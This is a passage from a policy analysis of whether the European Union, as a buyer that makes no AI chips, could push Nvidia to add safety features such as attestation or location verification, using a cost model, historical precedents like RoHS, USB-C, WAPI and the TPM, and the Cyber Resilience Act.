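A simple model shows how market size and the cost of a second version work together. Suppose that a large market requires a new safety feature. The producer can put the feature in every chip it sells, make a separate version for that market, or stop selling there. Its choice depends on six quantities:

- **N**: the number of chips it sells worldwide in a year
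- **s**: the market's share of those sales
- **c**: the cost that the feature adds to each chip
- **F**: the cost of designing the feature
- **D**: the cost of keeping a second version
- **L**: the profit it loses on each chip if it leaves the market and has to sell the chip elsewhere

Suppose a rule requires a safety feature that costs F to develop and c per chip to include. A producer sells N chips worldwide, a share s of them in the market that made the rule. Complying worldwide costs F + Nc. Complying only in that market costs F + D + sNc, because fewer chips need the feature but the producer spends an extra D on having two versions. Leaving the market costs sNL, where L is the profit lost on each chip no longer sold there.

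All the figures in this example are invented. Let N be 5 million chips, s 10 percent, F $100 million and D $200 million. If the feature adds $20 to each chip, the two ways of complying cost:

Worldwide: $100m + (5m × $20) = $200m

Local: $100m + $200m + (0.5m × $20) = $310m

The producer would rather put the feature in every chip, as Bradford's theory predicts. The order changes if the feature adds $50 to each chip:

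| Choice | c = $20 | c = $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Comply worldwide | $200m | $350m |
| Make a local version | $310m | $325m |
| Leave, if L = $20,000 | $10bn | $10bn |
| Leave, if L = $500 | $250m | $250m |

An L of $20,000 assumes the producer has no other buyer for the chips. It is about the gross profit on a $27,000 chip at the 75 percent gross margin Nvidia reported in mid-2026. Leaving the market would then cost the producer $10 billion, so it would comply whether compliance cost $20 or $50 a chip. An L of $500 assumes a shortage, in which another customer takes nearly every chip and the producer loses only a little through delay or a discount. It would still comply worldwide at $20 a chip, but it would leave at $50.

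The point at which a separate version becomes cheaper than a worldwide one is easy to calculate. Worldwide compliance is cheaper as long as the feature costs less to add to everyone else's chips than a second version costs to keep:

(1 − s)Nc < D, or c < D ÷ ((1 − s)N)

With the invented figures, that limit is $200 million ÷ 4.5 million, or about $44 a chip. Reducing the market's share from 10 to 5 percent lowers the limit only to about $42. Market size therefore has almost no effect on whether a small market's rule spreads worldwide, but it does affect whether the producer stays in that market. At 5 percent, which is closer to Europe's real share, leaving during a shortage costs $125 million, and the producer would leave even if the feature added only $20 a chip.

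By the same arithmetic, a country has more influence if it joins with other buyers. If several countries adopted one requirement and together bought 20 percent of the chips, leaving their markets during the shortage would cost the producer $500 million. Complying would cost at most $350 million, so the producer would stay in those markets at either value of c.

Growth in sales weakens the Brussels effect by making it easier for a producer to afford a separate version for Europe. If N doubles to 10 million and nothing else changes, the limit falls from $44 to about $22 a chip, because the cost of putting the feature in everyone's chips doubles while the cost of a second version stays fixed.

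The added cost c should also include the value of any lost speed. If a feature made the $27,000 chip 1 percent slower, and customers would pay 1 percent less for it, c would be $270, well above the limit. A producer would keep such a feature out of other markets if it could. Features such as confidential computing avoid this problem because they affect speed only when an operator switches them on.

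These compliance costs might all be small for a real producer. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The most expensive option in the example, other than leaving the market, costs $350 million, or about 0.3 percent of that revenue. Nvidia would probably worry less about this cost than about a delayed product, an annoyed customer or its own government.

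### What the model omits

The largest omission is the producer's home government, which can forbid a choice or change how profitable it is. American officials have already shown that they will decide who gets scarce chips first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on sales to China, requires exporters to certify that those sales will not delay any American customer's order. It also caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. A similar rule for Europe would shrink s, however much European buyers were willing to pay.

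Washington can also treat EU countries differently from one another, and the EU would then not bargain as a single market. The Biden administration's short-lived AI Diffusion Rule put Poland in a second tier with limited access to chips. Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs*, an opinion article, says the Polish government asked why and never got a clear answer.

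The home government can also help a foreign regulator. If Congress required location verification in every exported chip, Nvidia would already have paid for the feature, and meeting a European demand for the same thing would cost it almost nothing. Europe would then get the feature it wanted under a standard set by Congress.

The European rule is also fixed in the model. In practice, Nvidia could threaten to leave the European market to get the EU to weaken the rule, even if leaving would cost Nvidia more than complying. The EU may give in first because it relies so heavily on Nvidia. Soares reports that almost all the processors for the EU's planned AI computing sites are expected to come from Nvidia, and that much European software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, calls this an "Nvidia dependency trap".

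The calculation also omits two future costs. If a producer left Europe, AMD or another rival could win its customers, who might then rewrite their software and never come back. That makes leaving more expensive than the loss of one year's sales. But if a producer gives in to Europe, India or Brazil may then ask for a feature of its own, which makes complying more expensive too.

Finally, c can be negative. This may be true of confidential computing, which customers already pay for. The model is most useful for features that constrain the chip's owner.

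### The cost of a second version

D depends on where in the system the two versions differ, which could be the silicon, the firmware, the server or the cloud service.

A separate version of a chip is most expensive to make when it needs new circuits. The producer then has to design, test and manufacture two different chips, predict demand for each, and repeat much of this work for the next generation. But a manufacturer can sometimes avoid a second design by putting the same circuits on every chip and permanently disabling some of them on the chips meant for a particular market. This makes it cheap to remove a feature from a finished design. A manufacturer cannot add a feature this way if the design lacks the circuits for it.

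For firmware, D is low. Avellar and Grunewald estimated that developing location checks would cost under $1 million, and a separate release for one region might cost a few million dollars a year in testing and support. Suppose it costs $5 million, another invented figure. With the other numbers unchanged, the limit on c falls to about $1.10 a chip. Since copying firmware onto another chip costs almost nothing, c may well be below that limit. Cost would then hardly affect the decision, and the producer could decide based on whether customers elsewhere wanted the feature.

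Many servers already vary from order to order. A builder such as Dell could fit a different network card or a tamper-evident case to the machines it sends to Europe without Nvidia changing its production. European orders are probably large enough to interest a server builder. For example, the French AI company Mistral has lined up 13,800 GPUs for a data centre near Paris, according to Soares. The server builder would bear most of the cost of D, and would have little reason to install the same equipment in America.

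A cloud service is the easiest of the four to vary by region. A cloud company can require attestation for every customer in Frankfurt and leave it optional in Ohio, using the same chips and firmware. The EU would need to persuade only a handful of large companies, most of which have other business in Europe to protect. But these companies can use only the features a chip already has, so this route suits confidential computing much better than it suits flexHEG.

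The EU could therefore get most of the changes that don't require a new chip design, and no one else would be affected. That might be enough for a regulator that mainly wants to protect European hospitals, but not for one worried about dangerous training runs in Texas.

### The chips Nvidia made for China

Nvidia has made regional versions of its chips. When American export controls limited the performance of chips sold to China, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay within those limits, followed by the H20 after the United States tightened them. These chips show that Nvidia will keep a separate version for a market it considers valuable, and that customers will buy it.

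Europe is probably valuable enough by that standard. If it accounts for 5 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales, it brings in about $5.4 billion a quarter, or more than $21 billion a year. Nvidia's total revenue from companies headquartered in China was $12.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2024, around the time it introduced the H20, according to *Segment Information*. The comparison is loose because the European figure is based on location and the Chinese one on headquarters, but it suggests that Nvidia could afford to make a European chip if it had to.

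The H20 shows that a separate version can also be a bad investment. In early 2025 the American government began to require a licence for it, and demand fell. Nvidia's annual report (2026) records a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchases the company had already promised to make. Nvidia obtained some licences in August 2025 but earned only about $60 million under them. The charge is more than 22 times the hypothetical $200 million for D, although it resulted from an unexpected political decision and not from the ordinary cost of keeping a second version.

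A European version would carry less of this risk. Nvidia deliberately weakened the H20, so customers who could buy the full version had little use for it. A chip with an extra security feature would be about as fast as the standard one, so Nvidia could sell leftover stock in other countries, though it might first have to disable any feature that reported on the owner.

The Chinese versions are stronger evidence that Nvidia can remove something from a chip for one market than that it would add something. If the EU persuaded Nvidia to add security circuits to its standard design, Nvidia could disable them in chips for other markets, much as it limited performance for China. Europe would then have less reason to take hope from Engler's point that hardware is hard to vary.

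Washington has since changed its approach. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case licences for the H200 and comparable chips, but only if they were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so Nvidia could not qualify by designing a new chip for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security limits the number of chips exported, requires the recipient to screen its users, and has an independent laboratory test samples of each shipment. This testing is a form of hardware certification, but European laboratories cannot take part because the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there.

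China is also the closest thing to a real test of how losing a large group of customers affects Nvidia. Between the fiscal years ending in January 2025 and January 2026, Nvidia's revenue from companies with headquarters in China fell by about a fifth, from $25.0 billion to $19.7 billion. Its total revenue rose by about 65 percent over the same period, and the company hardly seems to have suffered. China's share of the total fell from 19 to 9 percent.

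Nvidia did not choose to give up its sales in China, and some Chinese demand still reached it through smuggling and overseas data centres. It might also have grown faster with those sales. Even so, these figures give little reason to think that losing Europe's 5 percent would force Nvidia to redesign its chips, at least while other customers want all it can make.

### Scarcity and bargaining power

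AI chips are now very scarce. On the August 2026 call, Kress said she expected Nvidia's revenue to grow by about 70 percent in the fiscal year to January 2028, and that customers' forecasts implied even faster growth. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that year. In November she raised the growth forecast to 75 percent but said demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia also plans to raise its prices.

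Nvidia has an interest in telling investors that it could sell more, but it has also made purchase commitments that would be foolish if it did not believe this. These commitments, for components and manufacturing capacity, rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, with most of the latest increase going to memory. Europe 2031 also considers chip production close to its maximum, regardless of where the chips go.

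In a shortage, L can fall to almost nothing. Nvidia has kept to the prices it agreed in earlier orders even as its costs rose, so if a European customer dropped out, the next one would pay about the same, or more under the new prices. Other customers are large enough to take the chips. Amazon's cloud business alone plans to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs over about two years, twice as many as the model's hypothetical market would buy in that time.

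A European threat to shut Nvidia out is therefore weak at present. Because L is near zero, Nvidia could respond to even a cheap requirement by selling the chips elsewhere for a year or two. It would have a stronger reason to comply if it expected to need the European market later.

Many of the customers waiting for chips cannot pay for them without help. Nvidia reports in its filing that AI cloud companies and model developers often lack the credit to finance their data centres, and that it has begun to guarantee some of their costs. By October 2026 its maximum exposure under these guarantees was $118 billion, of which $105 billion was for a single campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. Kress expected AI companies that need such support to provide roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business in the next fiscal year. If lenders lost confidence in AI, some of these customers could quickly drop out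 of the queue. A European government or telecoms company that did not need such help would then look much more attractive to Nvidia.

Nvidia's biggest customers are also becoming its competitors. The largest cloud companies provided $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the October quarter. Nvidia's chips supply a little over 60 percent of the world's AI computing, and chips designed by Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. When an analyst asked in November whether Nvidia would accept lower profits to defend its market share against such chips, Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, avoided the question.

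Smaller cloud companies, ordinary businesses and governments are much less likely to design their own chips. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industry and enterprises nearly tripled in the year to October 2026, while its sales to the largest cloud companies grew by 71 percent. Sales for "sovereign AI", meaning computing that countries want under their own control, more than tripled in the year to July. Nvidia makes most of these sales through regional cloud companies, because governments will often give a local company land and power that they would refuse to a large foreign one. A non-producer's government can influence these customers' purchases most directly. If the large cloud companies switched to their own chips, Nvidia would depend more on its other customers, and L would rise.

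A requirement for new silicon would also take years to affect the chips on sale. If the EU adopted one in 2027, Nvidia would have to decide on the design during the present shortage but might not sell the chips until 2030. Supply could have caught up by then, or it might still be tight, since Europe 2031 expects limits on chipmaking machines to slow the growth of AI computing through 2031. Nvidia would have to weigh easy sales now against a future market that neither it nor the EU can predict. With firmware, the EU could wait until chips were easier to find before asking for changes.

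## Past attempts by buying countries to set hardware standards

Several governments have tried to dictate what foreign designers put into hardware or leave out of it. Unlike a model with invented figures, these attempts can show, for example, when a producer gives in and what its home government does. The best-known cases concern chemicals and phone sockets, but those concerning encryption and surveillance have more in common with safety features in AI chips.

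### Hazardous substances in electronics

The EU's Restriction of Hazardous Substances Directive (RoHS) took effect in July 2006. It barred companies from selling electrical and electronic equipment in Europe that contained more than a trace of lead, mercury, cadmium, hexavalent chromium or either of two families of flame retardants. That August, Chemical Processing's *The impact of the European Union's directives on the U.S* (2006) predicted that such European laws would profoundly affect product standards in the United States and the rest of the world. The EU later added four plasticisers, which brought the list to ten substances.

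Europe made some of its own electronics but imported many from Asia. Of the substances the EU's RoHS directive restricted, lead was the hardest to remove because ordinary solder contained it. Lead-free solder melts at a higher temperature, so suppliers had to change parts that could not stand the heat. Capacitor makers often do not know where their parts will end up, and factories that used both kinds of solder had to keep two sets of parts and machines apart. For many products, it was simpler to stop using lead everywhere. This gave RoHS the highest degree of influence, a change in the product sold worldwide.

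Many governments then passed similar laws. Katja Biedenkopf, a political scientist who interviewed people involved in China's version, found that the EU's rules both prompted and shaped it (*Hazardous Substances in Electronics*, 2012). She attributes this partly to China's wish to keep its electronics industry competitive abroad and partly to its growing problem with electronic waste. China adapted the directive because its economy, administration and legal system were not ready for the same rules. According to the National Law Review, it started with labelling and disclosure and left the ban for a second phase with no date. China now restricts the same ten substances as the EU, as do Turkey, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates, while Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia restrict the original six (British Retail Consortium, *Global RoHS legislation*). California's law is narrower, covering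 mainly heavy metals in lighting and electronic displays. *E-waste governance beyond borders* (Biedenkopf, 2010) links that law to the EU's through trade and through officials learning from each other.

IDE-JETRO's *Impact of Product-related Environmental Regulations (PRERs) on Policies in Asia* gives two reasons for Asian governments to adopt environmental rules similar to Europe's. Such a law prepares exporters for the European market, and it stops foreign companies from sending the country products they can no longer sell in Europe. The first reason hardly applies to AI chips, since the countries most likely to copy a European rule do not export any. The second might, because if Nvidia sold protected chips in Europe and unprotected ones elsewhere, Brazil or India could pass the same rule to avoid getting the worse version.

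RoHS also had exemptions, two of which covered the kind of hardware that now runs AI. The EU allowed lead in server solder and in the tiny joints that connect a processor to its carrier, because manufacturers argued that the alternatives were not yet reliable enough. European officials depended on the industry to tell them what was feasible. They would depend on it even more for a new security circuit, which only one or two companies could assess from experience.

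### The common charger

The EU first tried to standardise phone chargers by agreement. In 2009, the European Commission persuaded the main phone makers to sign a memorandum that made micro-USB the common connection. Apple signed too, but the memorandum let companies comply by offering an adapter, so the iPhone kept its own socket.

The EU obtained much more by passing a law. Directive 2022/2380 required phones, tablets, cameras and several other kinds of portable device sold in the EU to charge through USB-C from 28 December 2024, and laptops from April 2026. Apple had argued that a compulsory connector would hold back innovation, but it moved the iPhone to USB-C in every country in September 2023, more than a year before the deadline. Saudi Arabia has since introduced a similar rule.

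The EU makes almost no smartphones, so its USB-C requirement looks like a clear success for a non-producer. Apple could have made a separate European version of the iPhone. It already varies the hardware by country, with no SIM tray in American models and room for two physical SIM cards in Chinese ones. But using a different socket in Europe would have meant two sets of cables and accessories, and Apple would have had to explain to Americans why they were getting the older socket.

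Apple also had a lot to lose by leaving the European market. Its European segment, which includes the Middle East, Africa and India, brought in about a quarter of its sales in the year to September 2023. By comparison, Europe's share of AI computing is perhaps 5 percent. Europeans could have replaced their iPhones with Samsung phones that already charged through USB-C, but a European data centre that loses access to Nvidia's chips has no comparable replacement.

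It is hard to know how much of the change the EU caused. Apple had helped to develop USB-C and was already using it in its laptops and most of its tablets, so it might eventually have moved the iPhone to USB-C without the law. The law probably determined the timing. When the deadline arrived, Apple stopped selling its remaining models with the old socket in the EU but kept selling them elsewhere for a while, which suggests it was in no hurry to drop the socket where the law didn't require it.

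### Security rules for connected devices

In 2018, the British government published a voluntary code of practice for manufacturers of consumer devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras, toys and door locks. The three most important of its 13 guidelines were to stop using the same default password on every device, to give researchers a way to report security flaws, and to keep software updated. Britain makes few of these devices and accounts for a modest share of the world market.

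Britain's code spread because other organisations used its text. ETSI, a European standards body whose members include companies from many countries, turned it into a technical specification in 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. Finland, Singapore and later Germany based security labels on it. Singapore then agreed with Finland and Germany to recognise each other's labels, so manufacturers did not have to repeat all the tests. Australia based a voluntary code on the British code's 13 principles. Britain made only a few of the requirements compulsory, in a law that took effect in April 2024.

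This case is encouraging for countries without a large market, because Britain gained influence by having a usable text ready when others wanted one. It is harder to place on the scale of influence, because the spread of a standard does not show how many devices changed. Most of the guidelines concern software and company procedures, so a manufacturer could follow them in one country and ignore them in another. Where a manufacturer did update the software for all its customers worldwide, the change cost little.

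A British or European code for attestation on AI chips could start in the same way. But connected devices had thousands of makers, and they, regulators and shops all needed a common reference. Nvidia sells most AI chips and has already written its own attestation system, so it would have less use for one, although its customers might want one if they also bought chips from AMD or Google.

### China's wireless security mandate

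In 2003, China tried to impose a security standard on foreign chip designers, and several refused. The encryption in early Wi-Fi equipment was easy to break. China's information industry ministry organised a group of research institutes and companies, including Huawei and Lenovo, to write an alternative called WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure). *WAPI* (Gao, 2008) gives the most detailed scholarly account of what followed. In November 2003, regulators announced that all wireless networking equipment made, imported or sold in China would have to comply with WAPI from December. They later extended the deadline for foreign companies to 1 June 2004.

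The encryption method was a state secret. China gave it to eleven domestic companies according to Gao, or two dozen according to Cromer's *China's WAPI Policy*. To sell in China, a foreign company had to make an agreement with one of them, and many were its competitors. The chip designers feared they would have to reveal their own technology and pay whatever their partners asked. An official told Gao that the Chinese side wanted higher royalties than Intel would accept.

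Broadcom, then the largest maker of wireless chips, warned in January 2004 that it might not sell in China on these terms. Intel, which had reportedly spent more than $300 million promoting laptops with built-in Wi-Fi, also refused (IEEE Spectrum's *Top U.S. Officials Successfully Defend IEEE's WiFi Standard*). The producers may not all have acted together. InternetNews' *Intel Tells China* reported that Texas Instruments and Atheros would support WAPI, but the Consortium Standards Bulletin listed Texas Instruments among the companies that would stop selling.

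InternetNews noted that China was the world's second-largest market for personal computers but that few people there used Wi-Fi yet. The designers would therefore have lost little in the first year by staying away. China also had no good substitute, because it assembled many of the world's electronic goods but did not make the most important chips. By April 2004, only one Chinese company, Founder, had gotten WAPI products certified. Officials told Gao that Founder's access points did not work with existing Wi-Fi equipment and were too expensive to produce.

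In March 2004, the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative wrote to two Chinese vice premiers, calling the WAPI mandate a dangerous precedent for using standards as a trade barrier. On 21 April, China agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely, revise WAPI in response to comments from foreign companies, and take part in international work on wireless encryption. In return, the United States promised to ease some of its restrictions on high-technology exports to China, a concession China wanted.

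The dispute also raised a trade law question that nobody tested in court. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist, unless those standards would fail to achieve a legitimate aim. Cromer, then a law student at Duke University, argued that WAPI probably broke this rule because Wi-Fi was already an international standard. The licensing system was also a problem because China could have licensed every company on equal terms. A European rule for AI chips would be easier to defend if it used an open specification that Nvidia could implement without a European partner.

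China then sought international approval for WAPI from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where it competed with an improved security standard for Wi-Fi. In March 2006, 8 of 30 countries voted for WAPI, while 24 of 31 voted for the Wi-Fi standard. Some members objected that China had not fully disclosed WAPI's encryption method, so they could not rule out a backdoor. China complained of unfair treatment and had some grounds, because the United States had denied visas to three of China's five experts before an earlier meeting in Florida. Gao relied partly on interviews in China and on the website of the group that wrote WAPI, but criticized both China and its opponents.

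### WAPI in mobile phones

WAPI later succeeded on a smaller scale. In 2009, Chinese officials told the US government that they would approve phones with Wi-Fi only if the phones also supported WAPI. No written or published measure contained this requirement, according to an American complaint circulated by the WTO.

By then, China was a much more attractive market for phones, and the demand was easier to meet because a phone could have WAPI alongside ordinary Wi-Fi and China had signalled that it would license foreign companies directly. Motorola planned a Chinese version of one of its phones with both WAPI and Wi-Fi, while the versions sold elsewhere did not support WAPI (IT World Canada). Apple at first removed Wi-Fi from the iPhones it sold in China. It then appeared to have added WAPI to a new model, as Dell had done with its own phones (CIO Australia).

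As the model of a producer's choice would predict, China got local versions of phones that supported WAPI. Few people seem to have used WAPI, however, because their phones could also connect through ordinary Wi-Fi. A European rule could similarly lead to chips that support a European attestation scheme while cloud companies keep using Nvidia's scheme.

### What China gained from rival standards

WAPI was one of many Chinese attempts to replace foreign technology with a national standard. Breznitz and Murphree (2013) examined these attempts for a US congressional commission in *The Rise of China in Technology Standards*, using documents and more than 60 interviews. They found that most of the standards failed commercially, even in China, but that the standards helped Chinese manufacturers pay less for foreign patents.

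Breznitz and Murphree's main example is DVD players. After China announced its own disc format, the companies that owned the DVD patents lowered their fee from $21 to about $12 for players sold in China, but not for exported players. They lowered it again in 2004. Few people bought the Chinese format. Fees for video compression also fell. An older international standard had cost $2.50 per device, but its successor, which had a Chinese competitor, cost $0.15. Breznitz and Murphree's interviewees attributed the lower price to that competition. Prices for consumer electronics were falling anyway, so the rival standards may not explain the whole reduction.

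China also got the group behind Blu-ray discs to add a Chinese audio format to its international specification, in exchange for allowing Blu-ray products to be sold in China. A technical change like this is closer to what Europe would want from Nvidia than a discount would be.

Europe could try to do the same with an open attestation scheme or a guarantee processor of its own. Even an unsuccessful product might persuade Nvidia to be more flexible. However, China made about 70 million DVD players in 2003, three-quarters of the world's output, and the patent owners needed its factories to pay their fees. Europe does not make Nvidia's chips, so its alternative would have to be good enough for European buyers to use, or at least for Nvidia to believe that they might.

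### The Trusted Platform Module

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is the historical case whose technology is closest to that of AI chips. It is a small security processor that provides attestation for a computer, much as Nvidia's security circuits do for a GPU. A company can use it to check that an employee's laptop is running approved software. An international industry association, the Trusted Computing Group, writes the specification.

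China did not want to rely on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). In 2006 it set up a group to develop trusted computing with its own intellectual property, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. This led to the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), which uses Chinese encryption algorithms. China could also use its encryption rules to keep foreign modules out. According to a presentation from ICMC, *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), only products certified by the national encryption regulator could be sold or used in China, and the rules covered TPM chips.

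The foreign specification then became more flexible. TPM 1.2 was built around a fixed set of algorithms, but its successor, TPM 2.0, lets manufacturers choose among several. ISO approved TPM 2.0 as an international standard in 2015 (Microsoft's *Governments recognize the importance of TPM 2.0 through ISO adoption* (2015)). The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023), which gives each algorithm an agreed number so that devices can refer to it, lists the Chinese algorithms SM2 (signatures), SM3 (hashing) and SM4 (encryption). China's module standard has since borrowed parts of its structure from the international one.

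Accounts of China's ban on foreign TPM chips conflict. Ye, in *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11*, reports that the ban was in place as early as 1999. But the first TPM specification appeared later, so Ye is probably referring to China's general restrictions on foreign encryption products. kurtsh (2019), in *INFO*, a blog post relaying an answer from Microsoft staff, says that China had never approved TPM 1.2 but has approved TPM 2.0 since 2015. Some computers still lacked a module after the approval, and many people in China could not install Windows 11 when Microsoft released it in 2021 with TPM 2.0 as a requirement.

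Manufacturers also continued to make special arrangements. Lenovo's *TCM/TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)*, a page from a server manual, says that the built-in TPM is not supported for customers in mainland China, who can install a separate TCM or TPM adapter. Making the security processor removable kept the cost of a Chinese version low. SESEC reports that the drafters of a Chinese standard more recently made the TCM optional after a dispute over whether to require it.

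China therefore obtained a local version of the hardware and a change in the worldwide specification. The change was limited, because the registry lets manufacturers support the Chinese algorithms but does not require them to. It is also unclear how much Chinese pressure contributed to the change, because some older algorithms were becoming insecure, which gave the designers of TPM 2.0 another reason to allow more.

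This is still the most useful precedent for a European request to Nvidia. Europe could ask for an attestation system that accepts more than one set of algorithms and certificates from more than one authority, so that European bodies could use their own. Nvidia would not have to remove anything or impose a European choice on American customers. Adding support for another algorithm would usually be easy if the chip could run it in firmware. Changing who certifies the secret keys fused into each GPU would be harder.

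### India's tests for surveillance cameras

India has recently used certification to inspect foreign hardware closely. Since 9 April 2025, a deadline postponed from October 2024, manufacturers of internet-connected surveillance cameras have had to submit hardware, software and source code for testing in government laboratories before they can sell their cameras in India. The requirements cover the development process as well as the finished camera. Counterpoint Research's *CCTV Firms Brace for Disruption as India Tightens Regulations* reports that they began as conditions for public purchases and then extended to every connected camera sold in the country. Aaj News' *India's alarm over Chinese spying rocks the surveillance industry* (2025), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes clashes between the government and camera makers from around the world.

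Concern about Chinese surveillance partly motivated India's CCTV rules, but they do not name any country. They affect Hikvision and Dahua of China, Hanwha of South Korea, Motorola Solutions of the United States and India's own CP Plus, as Business Today's *India's CCTV crackdown over spying fears hits global giants like Hikvision, Xiaomi* (2025) reports. Manufacturers complained that India had too few laboratories, took too long over factory inspections and asked for sensitive source code. The government rejected an industry request because its policy "addresses a genuine security issue", according to minutes quoted in Malaya's version of the investigation (2025).

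India has since become stricter. From 1 April 2026, companies can no longer make, import or sell surveillance cameras that do not meet the requirements, according to Electronics For You. *Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing with the Other* (Krishnan, 2026) describes the change as a bar on Chinese companies. Both descriptions could be right if the rules are neutral on paper but Chinese companies cannot get certified in practice.

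India has clearly succeeded in keeping products out of its own market. It may also have made some companies change the cameras they sell in India, but there is little evidence that they changed what they sell elsewhere. India could be firm because it makes cameras itself and can import them from several countries. The EU would have no such alternatives if Nvidia refused to hand over its firmware's source code.

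If a government makes certification of AI chips compulsory before it has enough laboratories to test them, it will delay its own buyers, as India did with cameras. Europe would need fewer certificates because there are far fewer models of AI chip than of camera, but each test would require much rarer expertise.

### China's questions to Nvidia

Buyers can also use their influence against a safety mechanism. In July 2025, two months after American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a backdoor. China wanted assurance that it did not, and its state media and officials discouraged companies from relying on the H20.

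Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors but continued to develop location verification. By December 2025, it had privately demonstrated the software as an optional update, according to TRT World. A year later, it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. China's objections did not stop Nvidia from going ahead with location verification, even though China was a much bigger customer than most countries that do not make AI chips.

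They may have affected its form, since the software cannot disable a chip, but Nvidia also had other reasons to avoid a remote off-switch.

China could still refuse to buy. Nvidia's later sales of the H20 and H200 there were small, but it is hard to tell how much of this was due to China, because Washington also restricted the sales. TRT World reported that analysts doubted whether Chinese authorities would let companies buy the H200.

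China achieved only the lowest degree of influence, blocking a feature at home, and to do so it gave up some of the best chips it could legally buy. Huawei's chips made that loss easier to bear. A European government that distrusted an American location check would also have to choose between accepting the check and giving up the chips, but it would have no domestic supplier like Huawei.

### Comparing the cases

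The table compares the conditions in each case. Most entries are rough judgements because the available evidence rarely gives comparable market shares.

| Case | Buyer's share of the market | Substitutes for the buyer | Cost of a separate version | Home government's reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoHS | Large | Many suppliers | High for shared parts | No security objection | Worldwide change, with exemptions |
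| Common charger | Up to a quarter of Apple's sales | Many phones with USB-C | Moderate | No major intervention | Worldwide change |
| EN 303 645 | Modest | Many suppliers | Low | Several governments used the standard | Shared standard, uncertain effect on devices |
| WAPI, 2003–04 | Large for computers, small for Wi-Fi | None that worked well | High, because of licensing and disclosure | Cabinet-level opposition | Suspended |
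| WAPI in phones | Large | Chinese phones | Low | Complaint at the WTO | Local versions |
| TPM | Large | Chinese module | Low with an adapter | Part of wider disputes over encryption | Local versions and optional algorithms worldwide |
| Indian cameras | Large | Indian and other suppliers | Moderate, mainly testing and disclosure | No known reversal of the rules | Uncertified products blocked |
| Nvidia in China | 9% of revenue in the year to January 2026 | Huawei's chips, though weaker | Low for software | Pressure for more tracking | Mechanism continued, Chinese purchases limited |

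The two clearest successes, RoHS and the common charger, are also the cases least like AI chips. In both, the EU had a large market and many suppliers to choose from, and the producers' governments did not think their security was at stake. Lead-free solder and USB-C also existed before the EU required them, whereas nobody yet sells a complete flexHEG enclosure.

The WAPI dispute of 2003–04 is politically the most similar to the case of AI chips. A few American companies made the chips, the buyer had no adequate substitute, and Washington supported the companies' refusal. The TPM is more similar technically, and China's dispute with Nvidia is about AI chips themselves. These three cases suggest that a buyer can keep a chip out, or get a cheap option added for its own use, much more easily than it can make an American designer adopt its security system for all customers.

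WAPI is an imperfect guide to Europe's chances, however. China demanded that foreign companies use a secret method and work with their competitors. Europe could publish its specification, let anyone implement it, and ask American engineers to help write it. This would remove many of the objections that united the chip designers and the US government in 2004, but it would not give Europe a larger market share or another source of chips.

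Three of these eight outcomes show a standard or a change spreading widely, but the well-known cases make success look more common than it is. Researchers and journalists write about RoHS and the iPhone's socket because the rules spread. When a government considers a chip requirement but drops it after the producer says it cannot be done, the episode leaves little to study.

Buying countries look less influential when failed attempts are counted. Breznitz and Murphree cite research that identified only about twenty unique or controversial Chinese standards in the fifteen years to 2010, all in information and communications technology. None of the unique standards they examined gained significant support outside China. The list is biased, since disputed standards attract more attention than uncontroversial ones, and many of the Chinese standards were meant to help domestic companies. But China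 had a very large market and its own industry, and most of its attempts on the list still failed to change what the rest of the world bought.

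## How far existing law reaches the chip

China and India wrote new rules for the foreign hardware that worried them. The European Union already has a law that sets security requirements for nearly every connected product sold there, including AI chips. It is less clear whether this law, or any existing law in another jurisdiction that does not make AI chips, could require a specific feature, such as attestation that a European authority can check or reporting of the chip's location.

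### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that people can be expected to connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. Components sold separately also count as products, so the Act covers both a data-centre GPU sold on a card and the server that Dell builds around it. The company that markets a product under its own name bears the main duties, so Nvidia is responsible for the GPU and Dell for the server. Dell must also take reasonable care that the parts it buys do not make the server insecure.

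The Act applies only to products supplied on the EU market. If Google or Amazon designs a chip, installs it in its own European data centre and rents out the computing power, it is probably supplying a service, not a product. The Act leaves most cloud services to the NIS2 Directive, which sets security duties for operators of important services. This is a large gap because much of the world's AI computing runs on such chips.

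Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report serious security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. They cover each unit sold after that date, even if the design is older, but GPUs already on the market are exempt from these duties unless someone substantially modifies them. The EU's legal database marks the Act as changed, but the consolidated text still carries the original publication date, which suggests corrections rather than new rules.

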